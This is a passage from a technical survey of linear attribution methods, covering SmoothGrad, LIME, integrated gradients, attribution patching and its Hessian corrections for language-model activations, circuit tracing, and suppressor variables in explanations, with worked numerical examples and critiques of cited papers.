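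The attacks are several years old, and their measured results should not be assumed to hold for current systems. SqueezeNet and VGG-16 are ReLU classifiers without skip connections, whereas many language models use smooth activation functions. An attacker who can only replace whole tokens also cannot make an arbitrarily small change to the text. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey, which mostly covers work published up to the end of 2024, still lists manipulation among the well-documented failures of these methods but reports no new measurements of it.

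### Smoothing the explanation or the model

*SmoothGrad*, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_k),$$

usually with $n$ between 10 and 50. For the zigzag function, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives $(1, 0)$ to a close approximation once $n$ is large, which is a fair description of how the two inputs matter at that scale. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 would leave $(1, 1)$ almost unchanged. The user has to choose the scale, and the result describes a blurred version of the model. Nor does averaging make the contributions add up to the score.

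Dombrowski and colleagues get a similar effect by replacing the ReLUs with softplus units ($\beta$ around 1) only when computing the explanation. For a single ReLU, they prove that this equals averaging over noise of a suitable shape. In deeper networks, the two methods gave visually similar maps, and the softplus version needs one backward pass instead of dozens. Lowering $\beta$ brought back the original explanations of manipulated images. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map, but it was much harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed one.

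Training can also make the model itself smoother. The distance from an input to the nearest border, which Hanin and Rolnick measured, has an exact formula,

$$\min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\lVert \nabla z_j(x) \rVert},$$

where $z_j$ is the weighted sum of unit $j$, including its bias. Training that increases this quantity at the data points would enlarge the regions around them. That alone would not make neighbouring regions agree, and for that the training has to limit how much the gradient changes. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest constraining a network's nonlinearity as a defence against attacks on its explanations.

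Training against adversarial examples appears to help as a side effect. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that structures in the image become visible in the gradients of robust networks, however the networks became robust. The paper quantifies this as alignment between the image and the saliency map, which measures the map's appearance. Wang and colleagues found a much smaller gap in robust networks between the gradient at an image and the gradient at the nearest decision boundary, which is better evidence that the linear approximation stays accurate further from the image.

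Smoothing the explanation means the explained function differs from the deployed one. Retraining avoids this difference but doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

### Fitting a linear function instead of taking the tangent

A tangent uses the model's slope at one point. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, evaluates the model at many points around the input and fits a linear function to the results. It needs no gradients, so it works for any model that returns a score. It usually switches off random subsets of the inputs, records the scores and computes the fit by least squares, giving more weight to samples that resemble the original. A variant, C-LIME, adds Gaussian noise to the inputs instead of switching them off.

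The fit and the tangent differ most near a kink. For $\max(0, x)$ at $x = 0.1$, the tangent has a slope of 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, about 54% of the samples fall above 0, where the function rises, and the least-squares slope is 0.54, which is also the average gradient over the samples. In general, the best-fitting slope under Gaussian noise equals the expected gradient, so C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same explanation.

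Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extended this observation to eight methods. Each one, they show, amounts to choosing the linear function $g$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\;\ell(f, g, x, \xi),$$

where $\xi$ is the random change that generates the neighbourhood of $x$, and $\ell$ measures the disagreement between $f$ and $g$. For some methods $\ell$ compares scores, and for others it compares slopes. The plain gradient is the limit as the neighbourhood shrinks to a point. Integrated gradients uses copies of the input scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1, and gradient times input uses only factors close to 1. FullGrad and DeepLIFT do not fit the scheme.

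The zigzag function shows how the methods differ. The table gives the value each method assigns to $x_2$ at two inputs with the same score. Methods that need a base point or an "off" value use zero.

| Method | Neighbourhood | At $(1, 0.505)$ | At $(1, 0.515)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | vanishingly small | 1 | −1 |
| SmoothGrad, C-LIME | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | input scaled by factors near 1 | 0.505 | −0.515 |
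| Integrated gradients | input scaled by factors from 0 to 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | inputs switched off | 0.005 | 0.005 |

(KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by a weighted linear fit.) Every row is a correct fit for its own neighbourhood. Han and colleagues use this to explain why methods disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5.

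Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $D$ be the smallest worst-case error, over all possible inputs, that any linear function can achieve. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another on which its error reaches at least $D$. This is because the explanation is a linear function, so its worst error over all inputs is at least $D$, and any neighbourhood containing the input where that error occurs can serve as this second neighbourhood. If the model is linear, $D$ is zero and the bound is trivial.

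The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the neighbourhood where an explanation fits badly may consist of inputs that nobody cares about. It is still useful because it implies that no explanation is best until someone specifies the neighbourhood. The best linear explanation is then the linear function that fits the model most closely there.

Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that recovers the model's weights when the model is linear. For continuous inputs, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME meet this criterion. The other five methods fail because they return $w_i x_i$ instead of $w_i$. But $w_i x_i$ is the contribution of input $i$ measured from zero, so the criterion by construction favors methods that measure sensitivity over those that measure contribution.

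Han and colleagues' objection to switching continuous inputs on and off is stronger. The function $\sin(\pi x)$ is zero at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so at $x = 1$ LIME would assign the input a contribution of zero, although the slope there is about −3.1. They add that LIME programs do not usually test the fitted function on new samples, so it may fit a few samples closely but describe the rest of the neighbourhood badly.

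The choice of neighbourhood also affected which method performed best in their experiments. On a network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features of a country, they altered the features that each method ranked least important and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. A test that blacks out pixels or deletes words therefore favours methods that describe what happens when inputs are removed.

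## First-order estimates for the internal activations of language models

A linear explanation is hard to check unless someone specifies which changes it should predict. Researchers who study the internal activations of language models usually specify a replacement. They replace one activation with the value it takes on another text, run the rest of the model and record how the output changes. A first-order expansion quickly estimates this change, and researchers can measure the estimate's error by making the replacement.

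### Activation patching and its linear estimate

*Activation patching* compares two prompts that differ in one detail. In the standard indirect object identification (IOI) task, the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The corrupted prompt swaps the names. The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt but overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run. This could be the output of an *attention head*, one of the parallel units in each layer that carry information between tokens. If the model's prediction moves back towards "Mary", the head carries information that matters for the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

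Let $M$ be a single score computed from the output, such as the log-probability of the correct name. Let $a$ be the activation in the run that receives the patch, and $\delta$ the difference between the replacement value and $a$. The true effect of the patch is

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a),$$

and *attribution patching* estimates it by

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta .$$

This is the usual first-order expansion with an internal activation in place of the input, where $a$ is the base point and $\delta$ is the deviation. The base point does not have to be a root, because the expansion estimates a change in the score, not the whole score. If the replacement value is zero, $\hat{\Delta}$ is minus the gradient times the activation.

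Estimates for different layers should not be added up. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for aligned prompts in an ordinary transformer, copying any layer's states at every position from one prompt's run into the other's moves the output by the full difference between their outputs. Adding the effects for 12 complete layers would therefore count the same difference 12 times.

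The result also depends on which run supplies the gradient. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) takes the gradient at the corrupted run and measures the deviation from there to the clean run. The choice would make no difference for a linear score. Suppose, however, that a head divides its attention between two tokens. If the first token's attention score exceeds the second's by $a$, its attention weight is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(a)$, which we use as $M$. With $a = 4$ in one run and $a = 0$ in the other, the weights are 0.982 and 0.5. Patching 0 into the first run lowers the weight by 0.482, but the first-order estimate from that run's gradient is a drop of only 0.071. Patching 4 into the second run raises the weight by 0.482, but the estimate from that run's gradient is a rise of 1.

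### Three passes instead of thousands

Nanda introduced the estimate in *Attribution Patching* (2023), a write-up of an incomplete project from his time at the AI company Anthropic, and gave much of the credit to his colleagues there. The aim was to reduce computation. Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each replacement, which Nanda described as acceptable for small models or coarse patches but impractical for single neurons. For a single pair of prompts, patching each attention head once in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, would take 144 runs, while patching each neuron in its feed-forward layers would take 36,864.

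Attribution patching runs two forward passes, one per prompt, to record the activations. It then runs one backward pass, which computes the gradient at every activation and so covers all the neurons. After that, each estimate requires one multiplication per number in the activation.

The method's speed made it useful for *circuit discovery*, the search for a small part of the network that performs a given task. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) estimates the importance of each edge between components and removes the least important ones. It reports better results than all existing methods, which had patched activations directly.

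*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) is the first systematic comparison of fast approximations to activation patching. Attribution patching significantly outperformed the alternatives tested. The paper also identifies two kinds of failure in attribution patching that make an important component look unimportant.

In the attention example, the error comes from *saturation*. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, the softmax is almost flat, so the estimate is a small fraction of the effect.

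*Cancellation* occurs when a component affects the output along several paths with opposite signs. Suppose one path adds 5 to the score and another subtracts 4, so the true effect is 1. If the linear estimate overstates the second path's effect by 25%, it subtracts 5 instead of 4, and the component appears to have no effect.

Kramár and colleagues propose a variant, AtP\*, with one change for each problem. The first changes how the method handles the attention softmax. The second, GradDrop, leaves out part of the gradient during the backward pass, which can stop opposing paths from cancelling. They also show how to bound the probability that important components remain undetected. They recommend using attribution patching as a filter before activation patching. False negatives are then the more serious error, because nobody re-examines the components that the filter discards.

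### An error formula and a reliability score

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, treat the error of the estimate as the remainder of a Taylor expansion:

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad H = \nabla_a^2 M(a).$$

The Hessian $H$ describes how the whole network after the patched activation responds. If $H$ changes at a rate of at most $L_3$ along the line from $a$ to $a + \delta$, then $|\Phi(\delta)| \leq L_3 \lVert \delta \rVert^3 / 6$. The formula treats the rest of the context as fixed, so it covers a patch to one component. Patching components $i$ and $j$ together adds the interaction term $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$.

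The bound depends on $L_3$, which the experimenters could only estimate, by computing the product $H\delta$ at three points on the line. With this estimate, the bound held for 82% of the tested head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It would hold for every pair with the true $L_3$, so in practice the bound is a rule of thumb.

They then define a *reliability score* for each component, the size of the quadratic term relative to the estimate:

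$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}.$$

A score near zero suggests a good estimate, and a score around 1 means that curvature could double the estimate or cancel it. In the attention example, patching from 4 to 0 gives a score of 1.9, a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable. The actual error is even larger, at 5.8 times the estimate, because the higher-order terms are large too.

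On 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, but only 36% of those had errors that large. Zhang and Wang report that the score distinguishes large errors from smaller ones much better when they leave out the quarter of components with the smallest effects or the smallest deviations.

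### Adding the Hessian term

The quadratic term can also correct the estimate. The *one-step correction* is

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{HVP}} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta .$$

A program can compute a Hessian-vector product (HVP) without storing the Hessian, which would have millions of entries for an activation with thousands of numbers. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiates the result to get $H\delta$. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching.

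If $\delta$ is large, a single quadratic step can be inaccurate too. The *multi-step correction* therefore divides the line into $K$ equal steps $s = \delta/K$. It computes a new gradient $g_j$ and a new Hessian $H_j$ at the start of each step, the point $a + js$, and adds up the results:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{K} = \sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\left(s^\top g_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s^\top H_j\, s\right).$$

Each step has an error of at most $L_3\lVert\delta/K\rVert^3/6$, and there are $K$ steps, so the total is at most $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/(6K^2)$. The attention example shows the improvement:

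| Estimate for the patch from 4 to 0 | Change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.071 |
| One-step correction | −0.207 |
| Two steps | −0.439 |
| Four steps | −0.479 |
| True effect | −0.482 |

In Zhang and Wang's workflow, a researcher screens all components with attribution patching and corrects only those with a high reliability score. On GPT-2, they report 97% of the benefit of correcting everything with 28% of the computation. But calculating a component's score already requires $\delta^\top H\delta$, and half of this number is the one-step correction, so correcting the estimate then takes only one addition. Selection can save time only if the researcher follows it with something that takes more computation, such as the multi-step correction or activation patching itself.

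### Local curvature and network curvature

Zhang and Wang's main theoretical claim is that the error comes from the network after the patched component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. For neurons in feed-forward layers, they compared the second derivative of the score, $d^2M/dz^2$, with the second derivative $f''(z)$ of the neuron's activation function, where $z$ is the neuron's weighted sum. Across three model families, the score's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimate with $\tfrac{1}{2}f''(z)\delta^2$ gave errors above 750%, which was worse than leaving it uncorrected.

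This shows that $f''(z)$ alone is useless as a correction, but not that local nonlinearity is unimportant. If $u = f(z)$ is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = f'(z)^2\,\frac{d^2M}{du^2} + f''(z)\,\frac{dM}{du}.$$

The neuron's own curvature is multiplied by $dM/du$, which measures how much the score depends on this neuron, so a sharply curved neuron with no influence on the output causes no error. If that factor is left out, curvature should correlate only weakly with the error, whichever of the two terms is larger.

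The results suggest that the local term matters a great deal for these neurons. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% for patches to the weighted sum and 6.2% for patches to the neuron's output, although the network after the neuron is the same in both cases. Replacing $z$ with $z + \delta$ is the same intervention as replacing $f(z)$ with $f(z + \delta)$, so attribution patching can start from the neuron's output. The 6.2% error there, obtained without second derivatives, is lower than the 15.6% error of the one-step correction applied to the weighted sum.

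The claim is more convincing for attention heads. A head's output goes through a linear map before it joins the rest of the network, so any curvature must come from later operations.

### Accuracy and cost in five model families

Zhang and Wang tested GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. The three tasks were IOI, factual sentence completion and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should complete the second year so that it is later than the first. For the last two tasks, they replaced one token of the prompt with a random one.

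In the four smaller models where Zhang and Wang surveyed all attention heads, the median error of attribution patching was between about 4% and 7%. The one-step correction lowered it to about 1% or less. But most heads hardly affect the answer, so Zhang and Wang's main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. These errors were much larger, and the table shows a selection of them.

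| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
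| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

The correction clearly helps on most IOI tasks. The smallest error in the paper is 0.62%, for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, but it is hard to interpret because, according to a note in the paper, Gemma's tokenizer splits the two-digit numbers that the task treats as single tokens.

On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to deviations too large for the Taylor series to converge. Taking five steps instead of one removed the problem.

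The remaining errors on the factual task need another explanation. For one head, integrated gradients converges to the exact effect as the number of points on the line grows. With ten points, its error on Gemma-2-2B's factual sentences was still 41%, almost the same as the five-step result. On Pythia-410M's IOI task, 35 points gave an error of 18.5%, slightly worse than ten. Two different methods that converge to the right answer should not both stop improving so far from it, even if a smooth function might need more than ten points. Some of the measured error may come from a mismatch between the estimated quantity and the measured effect, which higher-order terms would not remove.

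Zhang and Wang claim that their multi-step correction is more accurate than integrated gradients and takes much less computation. They cite an error of 18.0% with five steps, against 18.5% for integrated gradients with 3.5 times the computation. But integrated gradients with ten points had an error of 17.3% and took the same number of backward passes as the five-step correction. When they compared the methods on nine tasks with this equal number of passes, seven were statistical ties and the multi-step correction was more accurate on two. These results suggest that the two methods are about equally accurate in small models.

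A method that estimates the effects of attention heads one at a time, with more than one pass per head, takes more computation than measuring those effects exactly by activation patching. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 1,024 heads. Integrated gradients with ten points for each head takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days of processor time per task, which Zhang and Wang consider infeasible. Activation patching would give the exact effects with about 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

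A correction is therefore worthwhile only if it handles many components at once. An appendix describes a computation that multiplies the Hessian by all the deviations together and reads off the part for each head. The part for head $i$ is $\sum_j \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$, which includes interactions with every other head. For $M = a_1 a_2$ and a change from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 2)$, patching $a_1$ alone raises the score by 1, as attribution patching predicts. Half of the combined Hessian term for $a_1$ is 0.5, so the correction would change this exact estimate to 1.5. If the program works as the appendix describes, it saves compute but calculates a different quantity from the one in the formula.

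Another approach uses no second derivatives. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a few components account for most of the error, and that each component's error is similar across prompts of the same task. They measure a small set of components exactly by activation patching and add a learned correction to the estimates for the others. This should also correct errors that no Taylor term accounts for, but a correction learned on one task may not work for another.

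### Recovering circuits

Researchers often need only the ranking of components, in which case a large error may be harmless. On the IOI task in GPT-2, the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between estimated and true effects across all 144 heads was 0.568 with attribution patching and 0.567 with the one-step correction. The correction helped at the boundary between heads that belong in the circuit and those that do not. Of the 20 heads with the largest true effects, attribution patching ranked 19 in its own top 20, and the correction ranked all 20 in its top 20.

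A head in the fifth layer that detects repeated tokens, such as the second "John", has the seventh-largest effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score was 1.32, so the workflow would have flagged the head.

On GPT-2's Greater-Than task, attribution patching found on average 70.1% of the five most important heads. One correction step raised this to 72.5%, and five steps raised it to 83.2%. On a public benchmark that tests whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, the five-step version beat both attribution patching and a version of integrated gradients on two measures in five of six settings. In the sixth, indirect object identification (IOI) on Gemma-2-2B, that version of integrated gradients did considerably better on one of the measures.

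### Removing layer normalisation

Layer normalisation was an obvious possible cause of the errors, because it cancels changes in a vector's size and so makes the gradient along that vector zero. Nanda had called it "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for attribution patching.

Baroni and colleagues tested this by removing normalisation from GPT-2. They replaced each input-dependent divisor with a fixed average and continued training after every replacement to let the model adapt. The resulting models predicted text almost as well as the originals. They then compared estimated and true effects on 480 IOI prompts for three versions of GPT-2 Small: the original, the version without normalisation, and a control that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation. They patched the *residual stream*, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, because attribution patching performs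 especially badly there.

Removing normalisation did not improve the first-order estimates. Averaged over layers, their total error was 0.026 higher without normalisation than in the control, and the standard deviation of this difference was 0.082. Removal did help direct logit attribution, another linear method, which estimates a component's immediate effect on the output and skips all later layers. Its error fell from 49% in the original model to zero. Normalisation is the only nonlinearity on that direct path, whereas the effect of a patch in the middle of the network also passes through attention and feed-forward layers.

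The test covered only one small model and one task, and the extra training may have increased nonlinearity elsewhere in the model. Even so, the result makes normalisation unlikely to be the main cause of attribution patching's errors, and suggests that freezing the divisors, a common simplification, would not fix them by itself.

### A model in which the estimates fail

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used attribution patching on two robot-control models that predict movements from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instruction, for instance by swapping "left" and "right", replacing a word with a synonym or deleting the text, and used the error of the predicted movement as the score. They computed the estimates from 10,000 time steps of recorded demonstrations and then checked a subset of layers by activation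 patching.

The first-order estimates correlated strongly with the true effects for GR00T N1.7 (Pearson correlation 0.946) but not for pi-0.5 (0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero). The rank correlation for pi-0.5 was also low, at 0.097.

Changes of direction caused the worst errors. In four layers of pi-0.5, the true effects lay between −0.05 and −0.35, but the estimates lay between 0.0002 and 0.0013, so they had the wrong sign and were far too small in magnitude. Leaving out changes of direction raised the rank correlation only to 0.25, so they do not account for the whole failure.

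The cause is unclear. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects accumulate over many layers, and that a change of direction may cross a threshold in the network. Depth alone cannot explain the result, because GR00T's action module has 32 layers. The models also differ in how they process the instruction. GR00T uses dedicated attention layers, while pi-0.5's action module shares its attention with the vision-language model. Wulff and Cangelosi propose this difference as an explanation only as a hypothesis. Validating attribution patching on GR00T alone would have given no reason to expect the result for pi-0.5. Checking a sample of true effects in each new model takes much less computation than patching everything, and here it changed the conclusions.

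### A test close to the output

The estimate is most accurate where little computation remains. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it at the *readout*, the last layer's state at the final token, which in most models is followed only by a final normalisation and a linear map. They measured the difference between the logits (token scores before the softmax) of two answers. The median difference between their gradient-based estimate and the true effect of copying the whole state ranged from 0.05% to 3.8% across models.

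They took the gradient halfway between the two states instead of at the base point, and the pattern of errors confirms that this is a good choice. Most of their test sets include every pair of prompts in both orders. Averaging the base-point estimates over both orders amounts to averaging the slopes at the two ends of the line, which is the trapezoid rule for an integral. Taking the slope at the midpoint is the midpoint rule. For a smooth function, the midpoint rule has about half the error of the trapezoid rule, with the opposite sign. The two errors had opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases, and the median ratio of midpoint error to trapezoid error was −0.52.

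In the attention example, the slope at the midpoint predicts a change of −0.420 for the patch from 4 to 0. This closes more than half the gap between the original gradient estimate and the true change and, unlike the one-step Hessian correction, needs no second derivatives. Inside a network, however, each component has its own midpoint and needs a separate gradient computation, which again takes more computation than activation patching.

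Tanyel and Ayvaz mainly study a puzzle about methods that learn which part of a state to copy. Copying the learned part often changes the output more than copying the whole state does. The first-order expansion explains how. Suppose the two runs differ by $(1, 0)$ and the gradient is $(1, 1)$. Copying the whole state changes the score by 1. Copying only the part of the difference that lies along the direction bisecting the angle between these two vectors changes it by 1.207, and the remaining part contributes −0.207, so the total is still 1. A larger effect for one part therefore does not show that this part carries more of the relevant information, because the rest may change the score in the opposite direction.

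At the readout, this theory predicted the largest possible effect of a single direction to within a few per cent in tasks with two fixed answers, but it was much less accurate further inside the model. Over maps of six small models, the predicted excess of a learned part over the whole state had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the measured excess. At 4,894 of the 18,221 places in these maps, the effect of a learned direction exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly because the direction changed how later heads distributed their attention.

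### Relevance patching and attribution graphs

When the gradient predicts large changes poorly, a different slope may be better. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the deviation between the two runs but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. These can be more accurate when a unit is saturated. For the tanh unit, the ratio of output to input is exact when a patch sets the input to 0, but it can be badly wrong for other changes. If the patch lowers the input from 2 to 0, the output falls by 0.96, as the ratio predicts, while the slope predicts a fall of only 0.14. If the patch lowers the input only to 1, the output falls by 0.20, while the ratio predicts 0.48 and the slope 0.07.

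Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching over 100 IOI prompts on eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. *RelP* reports that relevance patching gave the more accurate approximation, particularly for the residual stream and the outputs of feed-forward layers. They measured accuracy by Pearson correlation, which does not change if every estimate is ten times too large. The comparison therefore supports using relevance patching to rank components, but gives little information about the size of individual effects.

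*Attribution graphs* go further by making the network linear before tracing any effects. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the feed-forward layers with a trained substitute whose output is a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then freezes the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values for a given prompt. With these factors fixed, the input to each feature is an exact sum of terms from earlier features, token embeddings and the substitute's errors. Each term is an activation times a constant slope, so each edge in the graph is gradient times input.

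Freezing the attention pattern has the same kind of drawback as Golden's frozen factors, because the graph omits every effect that works by redirecting attention. In the attention example, a feature that raises the score difference from 0 to 4 moves nearly half of the head's attention to another token. With a frozen pattern, the graph has no edge for this effect, however much it changes the answer. In the IOI circuit, the head that detects the repeated name matters largely because its signal affects which name later heads attend to. An attribution graph could show that a later head copied "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to "Mary" instead of "John".

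Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how much of a patch's effect remained when they held all later attention patterns fixed. Summed over the 18,221 places in their six small models, copying the whole state kept 90% of its effect, while patching learned directions kept only 61%. The 90% figure suggests that frozen patterns preserve most of an ordinary patch's effect, but it is a total, and the share at a single place can be very different.

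## What the contributions can and cannot be taken to show

Patching experiments measure how far a linear estimate is from the true effect. The estimate is exact for a linear model, but the contributions can still mislead a reader who takes them as evidence about the class or about what would happen if an input changed.

### An input that carries only noise

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a signal $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One sensor records the signal plus some noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and a second sensor records the noise alone, $x_2 = \eta$. The score

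$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

classifies every case correctly. Its weights are 1 and −1, equal in size, although the second input has no statistical relation to the class. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, take this example from a 2014 paper by Haufe and others. A *suppressor variable* is an input like $x_2$, which improves predictions only by helping to remove noise from another input.

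Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning how to explain neural networks* that the noise largely determines the direction of the weights. If the second sensor picked up only half of the noise, the weights would have to be 1 and −2, and the input without information would have the weight with the larger magnitude. The problem remains when the two sensors share their noise imperfectly, as they usually do. For Gaussian noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, Wilming and colleagues show that the best linear classifier gives the noise input $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times the weight of the other input. In one of their illustrations, the correlation is 0.8 and the variances are 0.8 and 0.5, which makes the noise input's weight slightly larger in magnitude than the other.

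When the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the inputs are $(3, 2)$ and the score is 1. All three base points in the table are root points, and none leaves a remainder.

| Root point | Contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 3 and −2 |
| $(2.5, 2.5)$, the nearest | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $(2, 2)$, the noise without the signal | 1 and 0 |

Only the last root point gives the noise input a contribution of zero. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that choosing a root point amounts to estimating the noise, which they call the distractor. Their method, PatternAttribution, estimates the distractor from training data. For a linear score, the method gives input $i$ the contribution $w_i a_i f(x)$, where $a_i$ is the covariance of that input with the score, divided by the variance of the score. In the example, $a = (1, 0)$, so the contributions are 1 and 0.

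Wilming and colleagues analyse many other methods on the Gaussian version of the problem. The gradient, LIME and SHAP (a family of Shapley-value estimates) all give the noise input nonzero importance. Integrated gradients does too, except when the base point has the same second coordinate as the input. For a linear score, the noise input's term is $w_2(x_2 - \tilde{x}_2)$, which is then zero, so Wilming and colleagues are mistaken in stating that the result holds for every base point. The methods that reliably gave the noise input zero importance all used the correlations in the training data.

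### Accounting for a score, changing it and predicting the class

Readers draw at least three conclusions from a large contribution: that the input accounts for part of the score relative to a base point, that changing the input would change the score, and that the input carries information about the class. By definition, a contribution supports only the first, and only if the remainder is small. The other two need more evidence. The noise sensor, for example, strongly affects the score but carries no information about the class. If it fails and reports 0, a case with a signal of −1 and noise of 2 goes from a score of −1 to a score of 1, and the classifier gets it wrong.

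How the score responds also depends on how the input is changed. Overwriting $x_2$ alone changes the score, but raising the noise itself by 1 raises both sensor readings and leaves the score unchanged. Neither change affects the true class.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual purposes of explanation all require a nonzero attribution to imply that the input is statistically associated with the target. Its medical example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees a nonzero attribution for age might then reject a sound model, and a researcher might report a link between age and the disease that does not exist.

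This is right for scientific discovery, and it is a serious problem for anyone who judges a model by whether its heatmap looks medically plausible. But it seems too strong as a requirement on all explanations. An engineer who wants to know which sensor failures would break the classifier, for example, needs to see $x_2$ credited. Haufe and colleagues also say that high importance on a protected attribute such as gender need not mean that the model uses it for prediction, since the model may only be removing variance related to it. Entering a different gender would still change the model's score, though, and an auditor may well want to know that.

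Using the covariance alone has the opposite flaw. If we add a third sensor that records the signal with some independent noise, and give it a weight of zero, its covariance with the score is positive even though the model ignores it. PatternAttribution avoids this because it multiplies by the weight. Because the covariance still has practical uses, the brain-imaging study *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* reports covariances with the predicted score instead of regression weights.

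### Noise cancelling in nonlinear models

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the example to a nonlinear score. Two independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ determine the class by the sign of their product. The inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $d$ is noise, and the score

$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$$

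removes the noise exactly. With $s_1 = 2$, $s_2 = 1$ and $d = 1$, the inputs are $(3, 0, 1)$ and the gradient is $(1, 2, 1)$. The pure noise input has the same slope as $x_1$.

Their correction, PatternLocal, starts from a local linear explanation such as LIME's and replaces each input's weight with the covariance between that input and the linear function's output, computed over training examples near the one being explained. In the example, this gives values proportional to 1, 2 and 0.

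Gjølbye and colleagues claim that the noise input gets zero credit in any neighbourhood that treats all directions alike, but their derivation uses the covariances of the whole data set. In a very narrow Gaussian neighbourhood the inputs are almost uncorrelated, so the covariances are proportional to the original weights and the noise input receives credit again. The correction therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to contain the shared noise, which makes the explanation less local. In their simulation, the correction worked and reduced the noise input's credit almost to zero.

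The example also shows a weakness in the definition of an informative input. On their own, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are as unrelated to the class as $x_3$ is, because either signal can occur with either class. A criterion applied to one input at a time would reject all three.

### The impossibility theorem

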